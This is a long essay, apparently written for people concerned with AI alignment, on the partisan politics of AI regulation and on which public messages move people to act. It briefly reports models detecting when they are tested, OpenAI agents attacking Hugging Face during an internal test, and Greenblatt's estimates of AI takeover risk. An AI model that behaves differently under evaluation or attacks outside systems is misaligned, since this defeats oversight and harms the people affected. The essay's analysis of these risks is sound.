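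Some lawmakers also cooperated across party lines. Republican Josh Hawley worked with Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and Republican Ted Cruz negotiated with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In January, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described Hawley as betting that fears about children, jobs and rising costs could turn Republicans against big technology companies. But *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found that lawmakers were under growing pressure to act but agreed little on how.

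### Factions that cross party lines

Gage divides AI politics into six factions, only some of which clearly belong to a party. A single spectrum from pro-AI Republicans to anti-AI Democrats therefore leaves out most of the debate.

Gage identifies six factions in AI politics. The Tech Right, which funds Leading the Future, believes that regulation protects established companies and helps China. It shares the Republican Party with the MAGA Populists, who distrust technology companies and have turned against data centres. On the other side, the AI Populists think the main problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. The AI Safety faction, which funds Public First, fears a catastrophe and wants binding rules on the leading developers. The AI Ethics faction has influence but spends nothing on elections, and the Pragmatists work on the text of bills.

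The AI Populists and the AI Safety faction want conflicting things from the parties, although counts of campaign spending often group them together. The AI Populists want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry. The AI Safety faction wants both parties to champion AI safety, so some of its money goes to Republicans. If the AI Populists succeed, a Republican who votes for safety rules will be helping the Democrats' brand.

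The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible alliances. One would unite the populist left and right, as Bernie Sanders and the broadcaster Steve Bannon have begun to do as a "pro-human" movement. It might seek pauses in AI development, bans on new data centres, limits on children's use of chatbots, and heavy taxes on AI companies. The other would unite moderates from both parties who want to speed up the use of AI while making data centres pay for their electricity and funding safety research. The think tank prefers the moderates and describes the populists unfavourably.

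Neither alliance is an obvious fit for alignment policy. The populists would support strict rules on developers, but many of them care more about jobs, children and electricity prices, and Sanders and Bannon would presumably disagree about how to use the revenue from any tax. The moderates would help by funding safety research and keeping the federal standards centre, but the think tank's version of their programme includes no power to stop a dangerous release.

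### Disputes among people who worry about AI

Researchers are also divided among themselves, and some of their disputes are older than the partisan ones. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Some of the harshest criticism came from researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and surveillance. They argued that the letter drew attention away from damage the industry was already doing and towards speculation. *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, describes how the exchange came to be seen as a choice between "AI ethics" and "AI safety", a division that still affects whom people in the field trust and work with.

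They think the choice is mostly false, and suggest testing disputed claims where possible. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have since tested one of the most important. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, published in 2025, reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The two concerns therefore don't seem to compete among the public. They may still compete for attention in newsrooms and legislatures, since a committee can't spend the same hour on both extinction and facial recognition.

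People who want a pause also disagree with those who support the more cautious companies. Anthropic's supporters argue that if somebody is going to build very powerful AI anyway, careful people should be among the leaders, so that they can study the newest models and show that safeguards are practical. Supporters of a pause reply that another well-funded competitor speeds up the race, and that a company with a reputation for caution makes the race look responsible. Much of the disagreement is about whether a pause is achievable. People who think it is will see the careful company as an obstacle to it, while others will think the protesters are opposing a company that could help them.

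The company leaders' call for a slowdown in September narrowed this gap but did not close it. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that pacing did not mean stopping. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned that pacing alone would not limit the long-term risk enough, because models can increasingly detect when people are testing them. Such disagreements are real, and not all of them are tribalism, but they hinder cooperation when people who agree on, say, compulsory incident reports won't sign the same letter.

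### Why the messenger matters

A party cue is a signal of where one's party stands, which people use to form an opinion on an unfamiliar issue. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested how strong these cues can be in "Party over Policy" (2003). He showed American students a proposed welfare programme that was either generous, paying a family with one child about $800 a month, or harsh, paying about $250. When no party was mentioned, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the harsh one. When Cohen told them which party supported the programme, they followed their party, even if that meant liberals backing the harsh version or conservatives the generous one. Afterwards they said that the details of the policy had persuaded them, and that party loyalty influenced their opponents more.

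Cohen had made up the programmes, so the students had no other way to learn about them. John Bullock (2011) gave people fuller descriptions of a health policy and found that its content affected their opinions at least as much as the parties' positions did. But Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) found that real cues about Trump's positions did influence Republicans. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues at different times, so the researchers could truthfully tell Republicans that he supported either. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him in either direction.

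Most people know little about AI policy, so party leaders could strongly influence their opinions. Trump could probably move Republican opinion on a specific bill more easily than on whether people should control AI, because voters have never heard of the bill but have already made up their minds about control.

A second explanation for party division is that people reason to protect their standing in a group. The legal scholar Dan Kahan calls this identity-protective reasoning. In his best-known experiment, he and three colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75 per cent of the cream's users improved, compared with 84 per cent of the others, but the cream looks successful because 223 is the biggest number.

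People who were good with numbers were more likely to get this right. Kahan's team then relabelled the same table as crime figures from cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. This time, people who were good with numbers did much better than others only when the right answer suited their politics, so liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more than those who weren't. If the same happened with AI, teaching people more about it could divide them further.

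That conclusion has not held up well. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) repeated the test on a large representative American sample and found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. Other attempts to repeat it have had mixed results. Political loyalty is also hard to tell from ordinary caution, since a person who already has good reason to believe something should look harder at a table that contradicts it. People do seem to judge political evidence unevenly, but there is little reason to fear that explaining AI to them will make this worse.

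People may also reject an idea because of who proposed it. In the 1980s Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked Americans about a plan for large cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When told it came from President Reagan, 90 per cent thought it was even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 44 per cent when told the same plan came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

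AI companies that call for regulation face suspicion about their motives from across the political spectrum. Sacks told Amodei and Altman that if their unreleased models were so frightening, they could slow down on their own, and that demanding regulation first would suggest an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies. Critics on the left have suspected the same. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company's motives are some evidence about its proposals. But they aren't evidence about whether an outside audit would catch a dangerous model, and a rule can benefit both Anthropic and the public.

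### Is AI going the way of climate change?

People who want AI safety to stay out of party politics often point to climate change. In Gallup's polls in the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans.

Part of the partisan gap on climate change opened during a publicity campaign in autumn 1997, when President Clinton promoted action before the international negotiations at Kyoto. The political psychologist Jon Krosnick and two colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats moved closer to Clinton's view and strong Republicans moved away from it.

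People often blame industry money for the party divide over climate change. Justin Farrell (2016) analysed about 40,000 texts from 164 organisations that opposed climate action and found that those with corporate funding wrote more of the divisive material. This shows that companies paid for doubt, but not how much of it reached voters. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of news coverage and found that reports quoted party politicians far more often than organised deniers. In a later article (2021), they argued that Republican voters had largely reacted against prominent Democrats, such as Al Gore, before their own leaders gave them a clear signal.

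The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest, since industry money could have influenced Republican politicians even if voters never read anything it paid for. But they have different implications for AI. If the money was responsible, campaigners should watch Leading the Future. If voters were reacting to their opponents' leaders, a famous Democrat who takes up AI safety might do more harm than a hostile advertisement. Barack Obama has already called voluntary standards inadequate, and it would be useful to know whether any Republicans changed their minds in response.

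AI differs from climate change in ways that should slow the partisan division. Oil companies mostly opposed limits on their product, while the heads of several leading AI developers have asked for them. Republican voters also have their own reasons to distrust Silicon Valley and dislike data centres, whereas few disliked petrol. But Trump has taken a position on AI more quickly and personally than any Republican president did on climate in the 1990s, and he has told his supporters that the two are the same sort of hoax.

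Party division didn't prevent all action on climate, but it made American policy unstable. Britain passed its Climate Change Act in 2008 with only a handful of MPs against, and many other countries cut emissions while American politicians disagreed. In 2022 Congress passed the largest climate law in its history, the Inflation Reduction Act, without a single Republican vote. Three years later, a Republican Congress ended many of the law's tax credits early without any Democratic votes, in the same tax and spending bill from which the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws.

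### An experiment on expectations

The right messenger might help reunite people whom party labels can divide. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, with 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans in September 2025. Each person picked a political issue they cared about, explained their view, and then had a conversation of up to four exchanges with an AI chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to present itself as a supporter of the person's own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with them.

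The researchers measured how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards the other, a gap that averaged 47.5 points at the start. They compared every other group with the people who had talked to an agreeable chatbot from their own party, because most political conversation is like that.

A chatbot from the other party that agreed with people reduced the gap between their feelings towards the two parties by 5.3 points, or 11 per cent, mostly because they felt warmer towards the other party. They also thought the parties were 19 per cent less far apart on the issue. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced the gap in feelings by 3.1 points, or 7 per cent, but mainly because they came to like their own party less. A chatbot from the other party that disagreed, as people would expect, seemed to reduce the gap by a similar amount. That result disappeared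 when the researchers counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position, so it may have reflected the chatbot's politeness.

Nobody's opinion on the issue itself changed much. When 1,627 of the participants answered again at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared. But people who had met disagreement from their own party still thought its members were further from their view of the issue.

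For AI policy, this gives some support to the idea of "surprising validators", Bristow and colleagues' term for people who publicly agree with the other side. A conservative who argues for safety tests may show Republicans that the idea doesn't belong only to Democrats. But the participants chose their own topics, so the experiment is a poor guide to an issue many people have never discussed. It also measured feelings rather than willingness to support a joint law, and the effect of one conversation wears off within weeks. Because a party's voters hear from its leaders every day, a few surprising validators would have to keep speaking out for a long time.

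### The case for accepting a party fight

Some advocates think the effort to avoid partisanship gives up too much. A party that is closely identified with an issue has a reason to keep working on it after news coverage fades. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 with no Republican votes, and it survived a determined repeal attempt in 2017, largely because millions of people would have lost health insurance. Courting both parties also has drawbacks. Public First spent money on Republicans who mostly lost, and a bill that both parties can accept may be too weak to matter.

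This argument is stronger in the states, where one party often controls everything, than in Congress. The big party-line laws of recent years relied at least partly on the special procedure for budget bills. A requirement to test frontier models couldn't pass that way, so Democrats would need some Republican votes in the Senate even after the 2026 elections. James Curry and Frances Lee found in *The Limits of Party* (2020) that most major laws still pass with substantial support from both parties, and that majority parties usually fail when they try to act alone. An AI safety law would also have more trouble surviving than the Affordable Care Act did, because people couldn't point to a disaster it had spared them.

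A better objection is that advocates may have little choice. In an earlier study of Senate votes, Lee found that senators divided more by party on issues the president had taken up, even those with no obvious ideological content, such as space exploration. If so, AI was likely to become partisan once it was important enough for a president to care about, whatever safety campaigners said. Trump's posts in September fit this well, because he attacked campaigners even though they had been careful to court Republicans.

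The opposite advice is to stay quiet. Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias have used the phrase "Secret Congress" for the bipartisan bills that pass because few voters are watching and neither party gains by blocking them. AI policy used to work like this. The NOTUS article describes a House task force of 12 Democrats and 12 Republicans that agreed on 85 recommendations at the end of 2024. One member remembered it as "a really fun experience". But two years later Congress had passed no law on frontier models. The members' good relations made it easy to agree on recommendations, but didn't give congressional leaders a reason to schedule a vote.

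Quiet work helps the parties cooperate, but Culpepper's research suggests that business also does best when the public isn't looking, so companies find it easier to weaken the result. A loud campaign makes that harder for companies, but it also makes it harder for the parties to cooperate. It may be possible to combine the two by using public attention to force a vote and negotiating the text more quietly, but the attempt in September 2026 failed despite plenty of attention.

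Still, a few Republican senators would be enough to pass a bill, though not to override a veto. Campaigners therefore only need to keep it possible for a small number of Republicans to vote for safety rules without seeming disloyal, which is more realistic than stopping the parties from dividing. This makes Hawley's position on AI more useful to them than a gain of a few points in a national poll.

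### What would division damage most?

International agreements are the most vulnerable to party division. The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, so the minority party can block one almost by itself. Presidents can make weaker agreements on their own authority, but their successors can leave just as easily. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again when Trump returned. Other governments that expect such reversals have less reason to limit their own AI companies in exchange for an American promise.

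Party loyalty can occasionally help people cooperate. Republicans who would have attacked a Democrat for trusting Moscow voted for Reagan's 1987 treaty to eliminate medium-range nuclear missiles, which the Senate approved by 93 votes to 5. If Trump negotiated an AI agreement with China, many Republicans would probably accept it because it was his, and most Democrats already favour caution. But he has shown little sign of wanting an agreement that limits American developers. Rivalry with China might also prevent an agreement even if American politicians were united.

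In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. An act of Congress is much harder to undo than an executive order, which is one reason to want votes from both parties for it. Partisan division could still weaken such a law, for example if a hostile president chose enforcers who didn't believe in the danger. Since developers release new models every few months, four years of weak enforcement would cover several generations of them.

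Sharing safety research seems to be the form of cooperation that depends least on party politics. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for signs of misalignment and published what they found. Within months, OpenAI's president and Anthropic were funding opposite sides of an election campaign. A year later, Altman took only hours to endorse Amodei's call for a slower pace. Companies have stronger reasons than party politics to keep research to themselves, such as protecting trade secrets, and these would remain even if every voter agreed about AI.

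Sharing information with the government is more vulnerable to party politics. American officials can test frontier models largely because companies let them, and a developer that the president has called an enemy may wonder what else officials will do with that access. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic over surveillance and weapons gave every other developer a reason to consider that risk before telling officials about a problem.

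## Should people worried about AI seek mass public support, and with what message?

Mass support would probably help campaigners win simple demands, such as compulsory safety tests, but nobody has shown that it would produce good rules for alignment. In experiments, warnings of human extinction are the least effective messages for moving people to act. Messages about jobs, children or the environment are more effective, but the people they attract may ask for measures that would change frontier models little.

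### How the field's attitude changed

For years, most people who worked on AI safety avoided politics. From 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, concentrated on mathematical research into how to make a very capable system safe. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in a 2007 essay that politics makes people reason badly. Others feared that clumsy outreach would make an odd-sounding worry look ridiculous, or antagonise the AI researchers whose help they needed.

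They also had reason to fear that publicity would speed up AI development. Some of OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they worried about dangerous AI, and the researcher Richard Ngo has cited OpenAI as an example of how raising the alarm can contribute to a race. In December 2022, the researcher Katja Grace argued in her essay "Let's think about slowing down AI" that the field had dismissed the idea of a slowdown without examining it properly.

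The open letters of 2023 made the subject respectable. More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause that March, although no leading company paused. In May the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, and signing was easier because it didn't call for any specific action. An October 2025 statement went much further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

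MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, then wrote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). 80,000 Hours, which mostly gives career advice, has also begun to address people who will never work on AI. Its article *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, November 2026) suggests seven projects for the general public.

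Protest groups had started earlier. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international pause on the most powerful AI systems. The smaller American group Stop AI has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and in September 2025 activists went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind. About 300 people joined PauseAI's London protest in February 2026, its largest up to then. The forum essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts this turnout with the hundreds of thousands of people it says are organising against local data centres, and blames the extinction message for the difference.

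That comparison is a little unfair to PauseAI, because a town council can reject a data centre at its next meeting, while nobody in London can grant a worldwide pause. People may stay at home because they think they can't win, whatever they think of the message.

Other campaigns about AI have little connection to the safety field. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren among those involved. Devlin (2026) writes in *Down with AI doom* that people in Britain are increasingly frustrated at having no say in how the technology develops. Someone with that complaint might well support rules for frontier models, but a right to refuse AI at work could satisfy them just as well.

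### The case for a movement

The argument for mass pressure starts from the premise that companies do too little about safety without it. A developer that spends an extra three months on tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has said that researchers now know of about 40 measures, none of them especially hard, that would probably deal with much of the risk from misaligned AI. But he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will have the time or willingness to adopt. SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35 per cent, to Anthropic. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored only 59 per cent.

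Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, has tried to estimate how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He put the risk at about 45 per cent if companies and governments try roughly as hard as they do now, and at 7 per cent under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. He later raised the second figure to about 19 per cent. These are one well-informed person's guesses, and the size of the revision shows how rough they are. But even half the difference between the two scenarios would be a good reason to care about politics.

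Wiblin argues that the public could have more influence on the outcome than AI companies do. Large majorities already want more careful development, but the issue isn't yet important enough to them. Politicians particularly fear blame for a disaster they had been warned about, which fits Weaver's theory of blame avoidance. So a campaign could work without deciding many votes, as long as politicians expect people to remember the warning.

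Wiblin also thinks the American government could fairly easily stop a race to superintelligence if that were its top priority, because the work needs rare expertise and tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines. This is plausible for American companies but less convincing for China, whose government would have to agree.

*Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* adds an example of how slowly Congress can act on a danger that doesn't threaten its members' seats. American regulators didn't ban chrysotile, a common type of asbestos, until 2024, long after people knew that asbestos causes cancer. Commenters replied that the field had already stopped avoiding elections, and pointed to its support for candidates such as Alex Bores and Scott Wiener.

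One of them also questioned the author's plan to run the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz for president. If lobbying gives a 10 per cent chance that whichever ordinary candidate wins will accept a treaty, and campaigning for an outsider gives a 1 per cent chance of electing somebody certain to want one, then a field that can do only one should lobby. The author answered that the two go together, because politicians won't listen to lobbyists until they can see that voters care. Much of the disagreement about mass campaigns is over whether that is true. ControlAI's signatures from British parliamentarians suggest that lobbying can win sympathy without a mass movement, though its lobbying has not yet led to a law.

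### Leicht's case against seeking attention

In *Seductive Salience*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that once AI matters to voters, politicians will use it to make points they already wanted to make. If unemployment rises, he expects them to blame AI whether or not it is the cause. He thinks the strength of the demand for regulation will then depend more on the economy and the president's popularity than on what the models can do. In his view, campaigners are wrong to expect politicians to ask what the public thinks about AI policy and act on it.

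This matters most where a rule has to be precise. Leicht thinks frontier safety is such a case, because a crude rule could be worse than none. For instance, if a law makes it very hard to release a powerful model, the developer may use it only internally, where the public has less influence over it. Leicht would rather have the companies and their critics settle such questions quietly, and have both sides use their political money to keep politicians from campaigning on them.

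Leicht's main example is Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. AI safety advocates helped interest them in AI, and they responded with a bill that Leicht considers badly designed and almost certain to fail. He thinks the two politicians would have turned against AI companies anyway, because doing so suits their wider case against corporate power. In his view, the advocates would have done better to prepare sensible proposals on jobs and redistribution for such politicians to adopt.

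Leicht sees some value in public attention. He accepts that large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs would never pass without it. He also thinks attention is effective at blocking policies, as in the fight over banning state AI laws, when people who agreed on little else could all oppose the ban. That coalition began to split once the debate turned to what to do instead.

Public attention doesn't determine which policy is adopted. In September 2026, when concern about AI was high, senators proposed a duty of care, a shutdown button and a ban on superintelligence within weeks of one another, but passed none of them. But a rule can also lose its precision and most of its force in quiet negotiation, without any public anger. In New York, negotiators cut the RAISE Act's fines by 90 per cent and removed its ban on releasing dangerous models.

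Leicht also has to explain why companies would compromise in private, and his answer is that they should fear what populists will do later if they refuse. This is sensible advice, but companies will follow it only if they believe the threat, and someone has to make it believable. A campaigner could therefore accept nearly all of Leicht's argument and conclude that the field needs a mass movement to frighten companies into talks with its moderates.

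The democratic objection is that Leicht wants to delay the public's say on a decision that affects everyone. He admits that this troubles him, but replies that voters elect representatives to work on problems and can judge the results at the next election. That reply is less persuasive when the results are hard to see, and voters would have trouble judging a quiet agreement on model testing. By September 2026, frontier safety was also in the headlines and the president was posting about it, so it was largely too late to keep the issue quiet.

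### Which messages move people?

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran the most useful experiment on this question in early 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. The group registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick the analysis with the neatest result. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that, on an index of mobilisation, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all.

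The index seems to be a relative scale that sets the best performer at 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people acted, or that the environmental message worked seven times as well in practice. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a promise to act, though signing takes only a moment.

The order in the middle of the index may be less reliable than the top and bottom. Social Change Lab planned to divide people into eight groups in its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If it kept to that plan, each group had about 430 people. With about a quarter signing, the rates in two groups would have to differ by nearly six percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

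Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening and on harms to others they felt responsible for. But the researchers randomised what people read, not how angry they felt, and people who get angry about AI may be the ones who sign petitions anyway, so campaigners can't conclude from this that making people angrier would make them act.

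In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans that October. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants to get the public involved in AI policy. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four random messages each time, so they saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they might call everything important.

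Jobs ranked first, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest people. Inequality and mental health did poorly. Existential risk ranked last overall, though it was fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Because people had to choose between messages, one would have come out ahead even if none of them would get anyone to act. The paper describes people as choosing the message that would make them act, but also as choosing the one they found compelling, and these could be different messages. Its focus groups suggest the difference may matter. People cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This may help explain why job losses came well behind environmental harm in Britain. The same message did worst in both the British and American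 studies, but the American one didn't test environmental messages, so we can't tell from them which message is best.

#### Why does extinction do badly?

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people push away thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The explanation about death rests on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of mortality make people defend their existing beliefs. But when 21 laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments in a project called Many Labs 4, they found no clear effect. The finding that extinction messages do badly doesn't depend on the theory, but advice on how to improve them might depend on it.

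There is also a historical counterexample. In June 1982 roughly a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, which threatened everyone at once. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people then had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of their own cities. If that explains the difference, one terrible AI accident could make the extinction message much more effective. But even with that much public support, the campaign never got its freeze, though the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for one in 1983.

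Warnings about AI catastrophe may just need better stories to persuade people. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which stories about an identifiable victim raised concern. The most compelling was about someone harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent. That story was invented, while the others were real news reports, so people can apparently respond to a danger that hasn't happened yet if they can picture someone it would hurt.

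#### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics of the 2023 pause letter thought that warnings about existential risk distract from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found no such effect on the public. In three preregistered online experiments, different groups saw headlines about catastrophe, present harms such as discrimination, or AI's benefits. People were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout. The University of Zurich quotes Gilardi as saying that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

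Hoes and Gilardi's experiments mainly provide good evidence that one worry about AI doesn't push out another. The title of a forum post about them, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further, because complements would strengthen each other. A parent who becomes angry about chatbots, for example, may never think about losing control of AI.

### Has fear of losing control halved?

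*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also says that the Seismic Foundation found concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 per cent to 36 per cent in two years, while warnings about extinction increased. If this were true, it would suggest that the warnings were failing badly or even backfiring.

The claim of a change over two years is poorly supported. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) draws on a single survey, conducted in June 2025, of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, so it can't measure change over time. The 67 per cent must come from another survey, quite possibly with different wording or countries, and either difference could produce a large gap even if nobody changed their mind.

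Seismic's own staff describe the trend differently. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same June 2025 survey but write that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60 per cent. Their earlier figure comes from a 2023 British government survey, so their comparison has a similar weakness, but it at least shows that the 36 per cent figure doesn't capture all of the survey's findings.

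Polls that repeat the same question are a better guide, and they show general worry rising. In YouGov's American polls, the share who expected AI to harm society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports a rise in Britain too. Neither trend is specifically about fear of losing control of AI. Even if that fear really had fallen, campaigners would not necessarily be the cause, since people might have relaxed after using chatbots every day without incident.

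### Worry is not the same as action

Polls give little reason to think that worry about AI leads to willingness to act, or that willingness to act leads to support for a useful rule, though campaigners often assume both. In October 2025 YouGov found that 53 per cent of Americans thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Very few of them can have joined a protest. In the same survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

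People can also believe in a danger without worrying about it much, like the voters in Jain's article who expected extinction but left AI out of their top two issues. *Effective AI Outreach* cites an American survey in which 22 per cent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, but fewer than 10 per cent worried a lot about AI's negative effects in everyday life.

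The main studies each measured a different part of the problem.

| Study | What it mainly measured | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Worry about catastrophe and present harms | Whether worried people do anything |
| Trippenbach and colleagues' message test | Which messages people found most compelling | Whether any message leads to action |
| Social Change Lab's trial | Willingness to act, including signing a petition | Whether people would press for a rule that affects alignment |

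None of these studies measured the outcome that matters most for alignment. The closest measure was whether people signed a petition for "AI regulation", which could mean labels on AI-generated pictures or a ban on superintelligence.

In a hypothetical example, a message about extinction gets 2 in every 100 people to write to their representative, and half of them ask for independent tests of frontier models. A message about data centres gets 10 in every 100 to write, but only one in twenty of them mentions frontier models. The second message mobilises five times as many people but produces, on average, half a useful letter for every 100 people, compared with one from the first. The larger group might still help by making politicians nervous about AI in general, but the studies that rank messages by how many people they move can't detect this problem.

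### What would a larger coalition ask for?

A Social Change Lab article in Waging Nonviolence (2025) lists grievances first among the ingredients of a successful movement. AI provides plenty of them, so many campaigners want to start with harms people already feel. The AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* includes a call to present AI as something that affects people's material lives, not as "this abstract tech thing over there". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how climate campaigners made a distant problem tangible by connecting it to traffic pollution.

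The climate comparison is imperfect because the link between local harms and the wider problem is much weaker for AI. Car exhaust contains both soot and carbon dioxide, so someone who campaigns for fewer cars on their street also helps the climate. But a company can make its chatbot safe for teenagers while the underlying model remains capable of breaking into other people's computers. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so no rule about children's use of chatbots would have applied to them. People who fear for their jobs may ask for retraining or higher taxes on AI companies, and voters who opposed data centres in November 2026 mostly asked for land-use rules.

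*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that narrow campaigns can still lead to broad rules. In Britain, the death of the teenager Molly Russell in 2017 helped build support for the Online Safety Act, which the government has since extended to AI chatbots. According to the essay, AI law will probably broaden in a similar way, though this is unproven, because testing, incident reports and independent oversight help against both everyday harms and disasters.

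Some of the overlap is real, since an independent auditor who can demand access to a company's models could examine them for both risks to children and deception. But the Online Safety Act grew by covering more kinds of online service, a smaller step than extending chatbot rules to the training of frontier models. The essay also cites Illinois, which in July 2026 adopted a frontier AI law with yearly independent audits after an almost unanimous vote. This shows that a state can regulate frontier models directly, but not that anger about other harms made the law possible.

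Leading with the risk of extinction would lose some supporters from the start. One commenter on the essay thinks the arguments that AI will cause extinction are wrong, and would not join a movement focused on that risk but would join one about harms already visible. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. People with these views may be valuable allies on audits or incident reports, as long as nobody asks them to agree about superintelligence first.

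Which everyday harm a campaign emphasizes also affects who joins. In an American survey discussed in *What concerns people about AI*, the more conservative people were, the less concerned they were about inequality and bias from AI. Leading with those subjects would make it easier to portray AI safety as a left-wing cause. Messages about children's safety carry less of that risk, and in the American message test they also worked well with people who had no children.

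Recruiting people over lost jobs and then lobbying for limits on superintelligence also raises a problem of honesty, and members may feel used. A group could avoid this by stating both concerns openly. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that mentioning extinction wouldn't make people care less about everyday harms, though it might put some of them off joining.

Campaigners could test this fairly cheaply. They could show randomly chosen people messages about extinction, jobs, children or data centres, then ask everyone to write to their representative in support of the same rule, such as independent testing of frontier models before companies use them internally or release them. They would count the letters that mention the rule, then repeat the request a few months later. The effects would probably be small. In field experiments published in 2020, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that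 doorstep conversations of about ten minutes shifted attitudes to immigrants and transgender people by only about 0.08 standard deviations, though the change lasted for months. Until someone runs such a test, campaigners who lead with an everyday harm would be wise to include a specific demand about frontier models, because their supporters are unlikely to add one themselves.
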